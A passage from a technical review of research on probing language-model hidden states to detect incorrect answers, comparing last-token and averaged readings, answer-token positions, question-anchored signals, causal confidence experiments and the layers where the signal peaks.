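Several of the methods that gained most from truncation never use the last token. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of the ten samples, went from near chance to 0.75 with Llama. Ten responses that give the same answer but continue differently afterward can easily look like they disagree. Truncation therefore removes some text that would interfere with any detector that uses the whole response, so only part of the gain is evidence about the last token as a reading position.

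Measurements of the hidden states give more direct evidence. Fisher separation, which compares the variance between correct and wrong answers with the variance within each group, increased on all five datasets after truncation, for example from 0.0013 to 0.0185 on TriviaQA. The silhouette score, which measures how much closer each vector lies to its own group than to the other, increased on four. It stayed at about zero on HotpotQA, where the probe also gained least.

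### How much of this comes from the token limit

Before truncation, errors looked much easier to detect in Mistral than in Llama, with a difference of 0.13 in average AUC. After truncation, the two models were about level, with Llama slightly ahead, so nearly all of the apparent difference came from text after the first sentence. If Mistral's small gain from truncation roughly shows how much a model loses when it stops by itself, then about nine-tenths of Llama's loss depends on its continuing past the first sentence.

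The limit is separate from that habit. It determines where the text breaks off, which with Llama is often mid-phrase. A higher limit might have let the model reach a natural ending, or it might have produced another hundred tokens of repetition. Wang and colleagues kept the limit at 30 for all the question-answering datasets, so their results cannot separate the effect of the habit from that of the limit.

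The 2024 experiment by Orgad and colleagues suggests that the setting matters a great deal. Their models wrote freely, and on TriviaQA, reading the last token lowered AUC far more for Mistral-7B-Instruct than for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reverse of the result under the 30-token limit. The two studies used different prompts and different versions of both models, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the last token is simply worse in Llama. The prompt may also have contributed. The templates Wang and colleagues list are plain text ending in "Answer:", and if Llama received them without chat formatting markers, it would have been less likely to produce its end-of-turn marker.

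A token limit can also corrupt the correctness labels. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6 per cent of the model's answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2 per cent of the answers that could be parsed were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong at the lower limit were solutions that had been cut off, so a probe trained on those labels would partly learn to predict length.

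In the truncation study, the concern is instead that a response contains too much. A grader would mark the nationality response wrong based on its first word but right based on its last. Wang and colleagues do not describe regrading the shortened responses. If the labels come from the full text, some conflict with the sentence the probe reads, and truncation should help even more than the table indicates. If the shortened responses were regraded, part of the gain could come from cleaner labels rather than a better position.

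### How averaging dilutes a signal

Mean pooling uses every token, so it doesn't require choosing a position. But *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that neutral tokens may dilute a strong signal. A small model shows how large this effect could be.

Suppose that a probe turns each token's hidden state into a single score, and that at the answer token the scores of correct and wrong responses follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Let the centres of the curves be $d$ apart. The AUC is then

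$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $d = 1.5$ the AUC is about 0.86, which is close to what real probes achieve at the answer token.

Now average the answer token with 15 others whose scores have the same spread but no connection to correctness. The distance between the centres shrinks by a factor of 16, to about 0.094. The noise shrinks as well, because independent errors partly cancel, but only by a factor of $\sqrt{16} = 4$, to 0.25. Measured in standard deviations, the separation is now

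$$d_{\text{avg}} = \frac{d/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.5}{4} = 0.375,$$

which gives an AUC of about 0.60. A detector that was right about six pairs in seven is now right about three in five, although the hidden state at the answer has not changed.

Real token noise is not independent. The tokens of one response share a topic and a style, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of $\rho$, the separation becomes

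$$d_{\text{avg}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{n\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}}.$$

Even a correlation of 0.2 lowers the AUC to about 0.55, because shared noise does not cancel. Real probes, however, work with thousands of dimensions, so a probe trained on averages can weight directions in which the surrounding tokens vary little and recover some of what the one-dimensional model loses. That model explains the direction of the effect but can't predict its size for a given language model.

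If $k$ of the $n$ tokens carry the full signal and the noise is independent, averaging gives a separation of $kd/\sqrt{n}$, where $d$ is the separation at a single informative token. Averaging should therefore work better than using one such token when $k$ is greater than $\sqrt{n}$. The two methods break even with four informative tokens in a response of 16, and with ten in a response of 100.

### Last token against average

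In *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang (2026) compared the two readings on four models. They used 300 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 300 from HaluEval, a collection of grounded and hallucinated answers. Each input was a question followed by an answer, with nothing after it.

| Model | Last token | Average over tokens | Difference |
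|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.754 | 0.627 | 0.126 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.888 | 0.648 | 0.240 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 0.898 | 0.862 | 0.036 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.905 | 0.798 | 0.106 |

The last token had a higher AUC than the average in all four. The evaluation set was a third of the data, or about 200 items, so the difference for LLaMA could be due to chance, but the differences for Phi-3-mini and Mistral are too large for that. Yocam and colleagues list one best layer per model. If they chose it for the last token, the average was computed at a layer that may not suit it.

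This result is consistent with the answer-token finding, even though the last token did best here and badly in other studies. The input stops where the answer stops, as it did in the early studies of short statements, so the "last token" of Yocam and colleagues is the last answer token. Orgad and colleagues also found an advantage for that token in longer responses. Wang and colleagues' last token, by contrast, often comes some twenty words after the answer. Studies that recommend the last token and studies that warn against it can both be right, depending on how much text follows the answer.

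The average in this experiment has a further disadvantage because it includes the question tokens. Their hidden states are computed before the answer and cannot depend on it, so they contribute identical vectors whether the answer that follows is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues cite the same property of these models to explain why earlier studies found averages weaker than last tokens. Averaging over the response alone would at least exclude the question tokens.

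### Texts with no single answer

Averaging works better for some tasks. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) studies how to detect claims that retrieved documents do not support. Its data come from RAGTruth, in which six language models answer questions, summarise articles and describe structured records, and human annotators mark every unsupported passage. A response counts as bad if it contains at least one unsupported passage.

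A separate model, the observer, processed the documents, the question and the finished response. A logistic regression trained on the observer's hidden states reached AUCs of 0.73 to 0.80 across four observers when the states were averaged over the response tokens. Using the second-to-last token instead gave 0.63 to 0.70, even at that token's best layer. The AUC from averaging was higher by at least 0.07 at all 28 combinations of layer and observer.

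No token in such a response corresponds to "Hartford". The response may contain several unsupported claims, which can appear anywhere and span many tokens. A fixed position near the end will usually miss them, while an average always includes them, however diluted. The experiment does not contradict the dilution argument, because it compares averaging with a poor fixed position and not with a probe on the unsupported passage itself. It also measures something slightly different from the correctness signal elsewhere in this literature, since the observer judges text it did not write.

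In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), averaging across tokens detected a text's sentiment better than using the last token alone, by 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Averaging loses little of a review's tone because many words express it, but it can lose more about whether an answer is correct, which often depends on one name or number.

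### One reading for every answer

A language model's hidden state at the end-of-question token depends only on the prompt. If the model answers the same question 30 times and gives five different answers, the hidden state is the same each time, and so is the probe's score. The probe therefore cannot rank one answer to a question above another, and its AUC for any such pair is exactly 0.5.

The usual way of reporting results hides this. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly nine times in ten and a hard question once in ten. A probe that gives all answers to the easy question one high score and all answers to the hard question one low score has an AUC of 0.90 over the pooled answers. Most correct answers belong to the easy question and most wrong ones to the hard question, so the probe ranks most pairs correctly without distinguishing between answers to the same question. With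 one greedy response per question, as in the 2024 experiment, there are no pairs of answers to the same question to test.

Wang (2026), working independently of the group behind first-sentence truncation, found in *Confidently Wrong* that under favourable conditions a probe can do almost as well before the answer as after it. Wang asked three models with eight or nine billion parameters about company filings and focused on confident answers, defined as those that stayed the same in eight further attempts. For these answers on FinQA, one of the two datasets, a probe on activations averaged over the response had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best signal from the models' outputs. A probe on the last token of the prompt recovered most of that advantage, and taking the answer into account added at most 0.04.

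An early reading should lose least on confident answers. If nine attempts out of nine agree, the question almost determines the answer, and therefore the label. The scores should also be compared with a higher baseline than usual, because in a pilot, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of one model with random weights and still got 0.625, purely from surface features of the text.

RAGTruth is a less favourable case because each set of documents comes with responses from all six language models. The observer's hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for all six responses, though some are supported and some are not. Rathmayr and colleagues got an AUC of 0.52 from that state, barely above chance. Even with a shared state, this is lower than expected, because the share of bad responses in the test data ranges from 18 to 64 per cent across the three tasks, and a score that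 only distinguished the tasks would reach about 0.73. Perhaps the 5,000 training responses in this comparison came mostly from one task.

A probe applied at the end of the question can't distinguish between different responses to it, but a probe applied during the reasoning can sometimes do so well before the answer appears. Kirin averaged hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on these averages reached an AUC of 0.758 across questions. Much of that score may reflect question difficulty, because on a further 1,164 questions, simple features of the question combined with the model's token probabilities predicted correctness about as well. But given one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74 per cent of the time. An end-of-question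 probe would get 50 per cent, because it would give both responses the same score.

That comparison used 73 pairs, and similar tests on school mathematics and on a second version of the model were inconclusive. A language model fine-tuned on the visible text of the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so most of the signal may be in what the model had written by then.

### Choosing among 30 answers

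Orgad and colleagues tested whether a probe can rank answers to the same question. They sampled 30 responses to each question at a temperature of 1, which lets the model's answers vary. They scored each response with a probe at the last answer token and kept the one with the highest estimated probability of being correct. They compared this choice with the greedy response, a random sample, and the most frequent answer among the 30. The table shows the share of questions each method got right.

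| Model and dataset | Greedy | Random sample | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Math | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Math | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
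| Mistral-7B, Math | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Math | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

A probe at the end of the question would give all 30 responses the same score, so it could do no better than the column for random samples. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on Math, that column shows 0.52, compared with 0.70 for a probe at the answer token.

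When asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. A majority vote would return Caerleon, and a random pick would find Blaenavon one time in 30, but the probe gave Blaenavon the highest score. Orgad and colleagues chose this example from the probe's successes, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

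On TriviaQA questions where Mistral-7B-Instruct repeated one wrong answer in at least half of the samples but also produced the right one at least once, the probe picked the right answer 53 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a random pick. Where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common, the probe was right 78 per cent of the time and the majority vote 50 per cent. But where the model was mostly right, the majority vote was almost never wrong, while the probe chose a wrong answer over a right one on about a tenth of the questions.

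With the base version of Mistral-7B, that loss cancels the benefit on TriviaQA. The probe got 62 per cent of questions right, slightly fewer than greedy decoding or the majority vote. It again lost about a tenth of the mostly correct questions, and it recovered only 27 per cent of the mostly wrong ones. Picking a sample at random got 54 per cent right, so the hidden states help to rank the answers, but they add nothing beyond the answer frequencies.

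Generating 30 responses to every question takes a lot of compute, and Orgad and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnostic tool, not a way to fix errors. If they located answers in the samples as they did in their main experiment, the possible bias from answer extraction also applies here for the open questions.

Winobias largely avoids this because its answers come from a fixed set. Three of the four models gained at least 0.07 there over the best other method. The fourth, Mistral-7B-Instruct, improved only from 0.77 to 0.79. Its greedy, random and majority accuracies are all 0.77, which suggests that its 30 samples seldom disagreed and gave the probe few alternatives to choose from.

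## Why the answer tokens carry the signal

The last token of an answer is the first position where the model's hidden state can draw on both the question and the whole answer, and so the first where the model could check one against the other. This may be why AUC peaks there. But this explanation is incomplete, because a probe can also predict errors from features of the answer alone.

### What meets at the answer token

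In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the vector for "ford" at first represents only that token. Attention then adds information from "Hart", the opening words of the response and the question. After some layers the vector can represent both the answer and what the question asked for, so later layers can compute whether the two fit. The vector at "is" may already contain the model's best guess at the capital, but the answer tokens come after it.

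The first token of a name often doesn't determine the rest. If the question is where Yale University is, a response that starts with "New" is right if it continues with "Haven" and wrong if it continues with "York", but a probe at "New" would give both the same score. Greedy decoding reduces this problem, since the model then always continues the same way and the hidden state at "New" may already indicate which name will follow.

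Under greedy decoding, the model writes the token with the highest probability, so a wrong answer matches its prediction just as well as a right one. The hidden state can therefore reveal an error only if it contains information that did not determine the answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the difference between recall and recognition: a person who can't recall a name may still notice that a suggested name is wrong. A model might fail to retrieve "Blaenavon" from a question about a Welsh World Heritage Site, but once it has written "Caerleon", it may retrieve facts about Caerleon that don't fit the question.

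### How a small model learns to compare

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-layer transformer that develops such a comparison during training. Each training text has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects ("the capital of Connecticut") and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes ("Hartford"). With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that detects whether $y$ is correct can therefore predict $y'$ better.

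They found a weak version of this pattern in news articles. Human annotators had marked about 2.1 per cent of the mentioned events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random.

Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject that $y$ really belongs to. Attending to both $x$ and $y$ adds the following to a token's vector:

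$$\zeta(x,y) = \bigl(\alpha_2\, e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1\, e_x\bigr) - \bigl(\beta_2\, u_y - \beta_1\, u_{g(x)}\bigr).$$

Here each $e$ is a direction for a subject, each $u$ is a direction for an attribute, and the four coefficients are positive. If the text pairs Connecticut's capital with Hartford, the two $e$ terms point in opposite directions, as do the two $u$ terms, so each pair largely cancels. If the text names Boston instead, the four terms point in different directions and nothing cancels, so the squared length of $\zeta$ is greater by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$. The model then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length, which turns this difference into one that a linear probe can detect.

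The $e$ terms compare the subject in the text with the subject that the answer belongs to. This is a lookup from answer to question, so in principle it could expose an error produced by the lookup from question to answer. Experiments on the small model don't test this, because the model memorises every fact and its false attributes come from the training data, not from its own mistakes.

In a version with learned embeddings, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but true and false texts became separable only after about 7,500. Even in this simple setting, models with more layers sometimes carried the signal at the answer $y$ and sometimes only at the next token, $x'$.

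Ravfogel and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and do not expect large models to work exactly this way. In their experiment, "true" also just means frequent in the training data, so the experiment can't distinguish knowing a fact from being familiar with a common pairing.

### Cutting off the question

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo and colleagues tested how much the correctness signal in full-size models depends on the question. They used six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, four instruct models, and two models trained for reasoning. They sampled 2,000 training and 2,000 test questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things.

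GPT-4o marked the exact answer tokens and the exact question tokens. The question tokens are the words that name the subject and the property in question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" GPT-4o extracted right and wrong answers the same way, which avoids the possible bias in the 2024 experiment. Probes at the last answer token had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.94 for the six base models. Luo and colleagues give no AUCs for the last generated token, so we can't tell from their results whether the answer token's advantage is as large without that bias.

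They first calculated saliency, which estimates how much the probe's loss depends on each attention weight:

$$S^l(i,j) = \left| A^l(i,j)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^l(i,j)} \right| .$$

$A^l(i,j)$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in layer $l$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss. The final score averages this weight over attention heads. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the distribution of scores for attention to the exact question tokens had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign that some predictions use the question and others hardly use it.

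The peak near zero could also come from the formula itself. For logistic regression, the derivative of the loss contains the factor $\hat{p} - z$, the difference between the predicted probability and the label. If the probe is confident and right, this factor is almost zero and so is the saliency, even if the prediction depends heavily on the question.

Attention knockout avoids this problem because it changes the computation. For a probe at layer $k$, Luo and colleagues set the attention that later tokens pay to the exact question tokens to zero in layers 1 to $k$. They then sorted each case by whether the probe's yes-or-no prediction changed:

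$$\mathrm{Mode}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{question-anchored} & \text{if } \hat{z} \neq \hat{z}_{\text{knockout}}, \\ \text{answer-anchored} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The probe's probabilities shifted substantially in the question-anchored cases and hardly at all in the answer-anchored ones. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had much less effect, so the shift came from blocking the subject and property rather than from blocking tokens in general.

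Token patching tests the same distinction by replacing the exact question tokens with those of another question. For example, replacing "South Carolina" with "Ohio" makes the answer "Columbia" wrong. Luo and colleagues made these swaps only where the original answer was correct, and counted how often the probe's prediction flipped. It flipped much more often in question-anchored cases, and more often when exact question tokens were swapped than when random tokens were.

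Finally, they deleted the question, ran the model on its response alone and gave the hidden states to the probe. The probe's predictions again changed substantially in question-anchored cases and stayed about the same in answer-anchored ones. The paper shows the flip rates and probability shifts for all these tests in charts without printed values, so it is clear which group changed more, but not exactly how much more.

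### One threshold, two groups

The labels "question-anchored" and "answer-anchored" depend on a threshold. If a knockout lowers the probe's estimate from 0.51 to 0.49, the prediction flips and the case counts as question-anchored. If it lowers the estimate from 0.99 to 0.55, the case counts as answer-anchored, although the question made a much larger difference. Sorting cases by whether the prediction flips will also tend to produce groups with different average probability shifts, even if the shifts form one continuous range.

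Accuracy was higher in the question-anchored group. The models' responses also more often indicated that they could answer these questions, and the PopQA questions in this group concerned more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal relies on the question when the model has stored the relevant fact, and on patterns in the answer when it has not.

The sorting rule could produce the same link by itself, even if only one mechanism were at work. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a probe correctly classifies 80 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. The probe then predicts "right" for 560 answers, of which 480 are right. If removing the question makes every answer look wrong to the probe, those 560 predictions flip, and their answers form the question-anchored group, with an accuracy of 86 per cent. The other 440 predictions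 stay the same, and their answers form the answer-anchored group, with an accuracy of 27 per cent.

The same asymmetry would affect the patching test. If the probe has already classified a correct answer as wrong, its prediction can't flip to "wrong" when a new question makes the answer wrong. Real knockouts are unlikely to push every prediction in one direction, but even a moderate tendency to do so would exaggerate the differences between the groups. Comparing only cases with the same initial prediction and similar initial probabilities would remove most of this effect.

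Luo and colleagues treat similar trends at other token positions as evidence of robustness. But one of those positions is "is", the token just before the answer, where predictions can't use the answer. If some predictions there stay the same after question words are removed, they must rely on the remaining question words, the opening of the response or the probe's general tendency to predict one label. The same could be true of some answer-anchored predictions at the later positions.

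A response can also repeat words from the question. In "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia", the words "South Carolina" remain visible after a knockout or when the question is removed. A probe could still use a comparison between subject and answer, but the sorting rule would class the case as answer-anchored.

### Detection methods based on the two groups

Luo and colleagues trained a second probe to predict which group a case belongs to. Its AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 across three models. They describe this as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that flips depend mostly on the first probe's score, and the second probe recovers that score from the same hidden state.

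They used the group probe in two detection methods. Mixture-of-Probes trains one correctness probe on each group and combines their outputs,

$$\hat{p} = \pi_Q\,\hat{p}_Q + (1-\pi_Q)\,\hat{p}_A ,$$

where $\pi_Q$ is the estimated probability that the case is question-anchored. Pathway Reweighting instead changes the attention from answer tokens to question tokens. It multiplies each of these weights by $1+s$, with

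$$s = \pi_Q\,\alpha_Q - (1-\pi_Q)\,\alpha_A ,$$

so it strengthens the link to the question in one group and weakens it in the other. Training sets the positive numbers $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_A$ for each layer. Only the detector uses the changed attention, and the model's answers stay the same.

Luo and colleagues claim gains of up to 10 per cent in AUC. Their largest gain over an ordinary probe is slightly higher, with Pathway Reweighting raising AUC from 0.75 to 0.86 for Llama-3.2-1B on Natural Questions. Across the six base models and four datasets, Pathway Reweighting gained about 0.05 on average and Mixture-of-Probes about 0.03. A mixture of two ordinary probes gained less than 0.01.

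These gains are useful in practice but are weak evidence for two mechanisms. A mixture of two probes can draw a more flexible boundary than a single logistic regression, whatever the reason for the split. Pathway Reweighting also has extra trainable parameters, and the comparison doesn't include a version that adjusts attention without predicting the group.

### Knowledge of the fact or plausibility of the answer

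According to Luo and colleagues, answer-anchored cases show that an answer contains evidence of its own truthfulness. Some answers plausibly do, since a response might contradict itself, or its wording might change when the model has no relevant fact to retrieve. But whether a short answer is right depends on the question. "Columbia" is the capital of South Carolina but not of Ohio, so a probe that is given only "Columbia" can at best estimate how often answers like it are right.

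That estimate can still give a good AUC. Within a dataset, common names may be right more often than rare ones, and some kinds of question are easier than others. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) identifies question type and subject area as clues that let a detector predict errors without information about whether the model knows the fact. Llama-3-8B, for example, answered about 40 per cent of numerical questions correctly. An answer such as "1987" shows that the question was numerical, so a probe can use this clue even without the question.

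Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to remove such clues from the answer's hidden state. If $h_Q$ is the hidden state at the end of the question and $h_A$ the one at the end of the answer, they subtract the part of $h_A$ that points in the direction of $h_Q$:

$$v_\perp = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\,h_Q .$$

Yao and colleagues trained detectors on three general question-answering datasets and tested them on biomedical questions. Across four models, a classifier of the kind used by Azaria and Mitchell reached AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.64, while one based on $v_\perp$ reached 0.72 to 0.78. Some of the improvement may come from how they selected layers and individual numbers in the hidden states, but it still suggests that probes at the answer partly learn the question's subject area. The remaining vector still depends on the question, because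 attention had already mixed the question into $h_A$ before the subtraction.

The plausibility reading may also apply to question-anchored cases. A model could link a scientist with the city where she worked and wrongly give it as her birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that come from such learned associations from errors with no strong association behind them. Hidden states for the association errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detectors were ineffective on them. A probe may therefore detect that the question and answer are associated, but not whether the stated relation between them is true.

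*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found a signal that tracked whether a model kept its answer. Tran trained a probe on the averaged hidden states of answer tokens in the first turn of a conversation and applied it unchanged to later turns. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, the model repeated 81 wrong answers to TriviaQA questions. These answers covered 80 distinct questions, and the probe's score rose for 79 of them, although the answers were still wrong. The score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one. On held-out questions, the pattern did not hold for four of the other models. The second answer also has a different context from the first, so the score could rise for reasons unrelated to truth or persistence.

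Some evidence suggests that the signal reflects more than plausibility. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the direction separating falsehoods people once believed from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the direction separating true statements from false ones. At least in that experiment, having been widely believed and being true were different features. The paper also warns, however, that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

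A test that holds the answer fixed could separate the two readings. Researchers could collect many questions that a model answers with just "Paris", sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. If they delete the question, every "Paris" gives the same hidden state, so the AUC within this set is exactly 0.5. Any improvement when the question is present must come from the relation between question and answer or from the question's difficulty. Pairing similar questions that the model answers equally often would limit the influence of difficulty.

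The wrong answers should also be as common in similar contexts as the right ones, to rule out simple association. A probe based on stored knowledge should abstain on statements about facts the model could not have learned, instead of classifying them as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes this as a criterion for probes. A plausibility detector would still score some invented answers higher than others.

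### Causal tests at the answer and just after it

Probes alone do not show whether the model uses the correctness signal. A signal at the last answer token comes too late to change the answer, but it could affect the text that follows, such as a statement of confidence or a correction.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models evaluate their answers before being asked to in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* Their prompts contained a question, the model's answer, a newline and then a request to rate confidence. The newline's hidden state can't depend on the request because the request comes after it. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and TriviaQA.

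In a steering experiment, the researchers calculated the average difference between hidden states in high- and low-confidence cases, then added it to the hidden state at one token position at a time. This raised or lowered the confidence that the model later stated when they added it at the newline or the last answer token. It had no effect at the first answer token, the token just before the answer or the token after the newline. These results match the expected difference between the first and last answer tokens, although the experiment measured stated confidence, not correctness.

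Steering alone can't show whether the newline carries an evaluation or just a copy of the answer, so Kumaran and colleagues moved hidden states at the newline between unrelated questions. Moving a state from a low-confidence case to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between cases with similar confidence. The newline thus contains information about confidence that transfers to a different question and answer.

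They also traced where this information comes from. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed the first token of the confidence rating in about 20 per cent of cases. Blocking attention from the rating position to the newline changed it in about 21 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for a control token. With a longer prompt, the second intervention had no effect, probably because the information could pass through the many tokens in between.

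In their study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma whether its own answers were correct. They measured how well it told right answers from wrong ones by

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of right answers that the model accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A value of 0 means that it can't tell them apart. In some runs, the researchers corrupted all the answer tokens and then restored one hidden state. In others, they left the answer intact and replaced hidden states with averages, which removes information specific to the case.

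| Change to the model's computation | Layer | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.17 |
| Answer corrupted | – | 0.09 |
| Answer corrupted, last answer token restored | 15 | 1.23 |
| Answer corrupted, newline restored | 30 | 0.89 |
| Last answer token averaged | 22 | −0.21 |
| Last answer token averaged | 27 | 0.82 |
| Last answer token and newline averaged | 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the newline brought back about three-quarters of the lost ability. Averaging the newline alone hardly changed $d'$ at any layer, but at layer 27, averaging it together with the last answer token lowered $d'$ considerably more than averaging the last answer token alone. The two positions apparently carry overlapping information, which fits the similar AUCs of probes at the last answer token and the token after it. A probe could also decode information from the token after the newline, but restoring that token had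 no effect.

The result for the last answer token is harder to interpret. Restoring it at layer 15 gives the model back the identity of the answer, and later layers can use that to compute an evaluation again. So the result doesn't show that the token already carried an evaluation at layer 15.

These experiments test a model's reports about its answers, which are only partly accurate. Gemma accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. It was also worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones when the wrong answers were plausible. When researchers gave it wrong answers it had not written, $d'$ was 5.08 for unrelated answers and 2.57 for plausible ones. For its own answers in the full experiment, $d'$ was 1.67.

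One result is harder to attribute to plausibility. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, a probe at the newline predicted with an AUC of 0.61 whether the new answer would be right, compared with 0.48 for the model's stated confidence and output probabilities combined. The probe still improved the prediction after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for an estimate of how reliably the model could answer the question. An AUC of 0.61 is low, but the same test gave 0.77 with Qwen 2.5 7B. These results suggest that the state just after the answer contains some information about what the correct answer might be.

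In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), researchers tried to repair answers by copying hidden states from correct solutions into other attempts at the same problems. Accuracy fell, and in a model with three billion parameters it dropped to zero at a patching strength of 0.5. The paper concludes that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal. But it notes that the inserted states were incompatible with the surrounding computation, so the failed repair doesn't show whether the model itself uses the signal.

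## Which layers carry the signal

The 2024 maps show the strongest correctness signal in "middle to later layers". Later studies trained probes on individual layers and reported which layer gave the best results. Most found that the best layer comes before the output layer, but they disagree about how far before.

### Where studies find the peak

Models have different numbers of layers, so it helps to compare layers by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32, for example, has a relative depth of 50 per cent.

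Yocam and colleagues used 600 benchmark items with ready-made answers and found the peak at 47 to 53 per cent in all four of their models. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) also used ready-made texts, from three larger benchmarks, and read the last token. They found peaks at 44 per cent in a Llama model, 50 per cent in a Mistral model and 64 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

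Results from ready-made texts call for some caution, because the wrong texts may differ from the right ones in style. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that on HaluEval-QA, a measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94. A single layer is unlikely to retrieve the facts, so this score probably reflects surface differences. Half of the items Yocam and colleagues used came from the same collection, so their peak may partly show where such differences are easiest to detect.

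*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested every second layer on step-by-step reasoning and found the best results at layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. The table gives the median of the best layers on the three datasets for a probe at the second-to-last token.

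| Study | Model | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yocam and colleagues | OPT-125M | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| | Phi-3-mini | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| | Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 64% |
| *Streaming Hallucination Detection* | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 50% |
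| | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-0.6B | 19 of 28 | 68% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 57 of 64 | 89% |

Some of the spread comes from differences between models. Two of these studies tested both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and each found the peak about 20 percentage points deeper in Qwen, even though one used ready-made texts and the other step-by-step reasoning. A rule of thumb based on Llama and Mistral may therefore point to layers that are too early for Qwen models.

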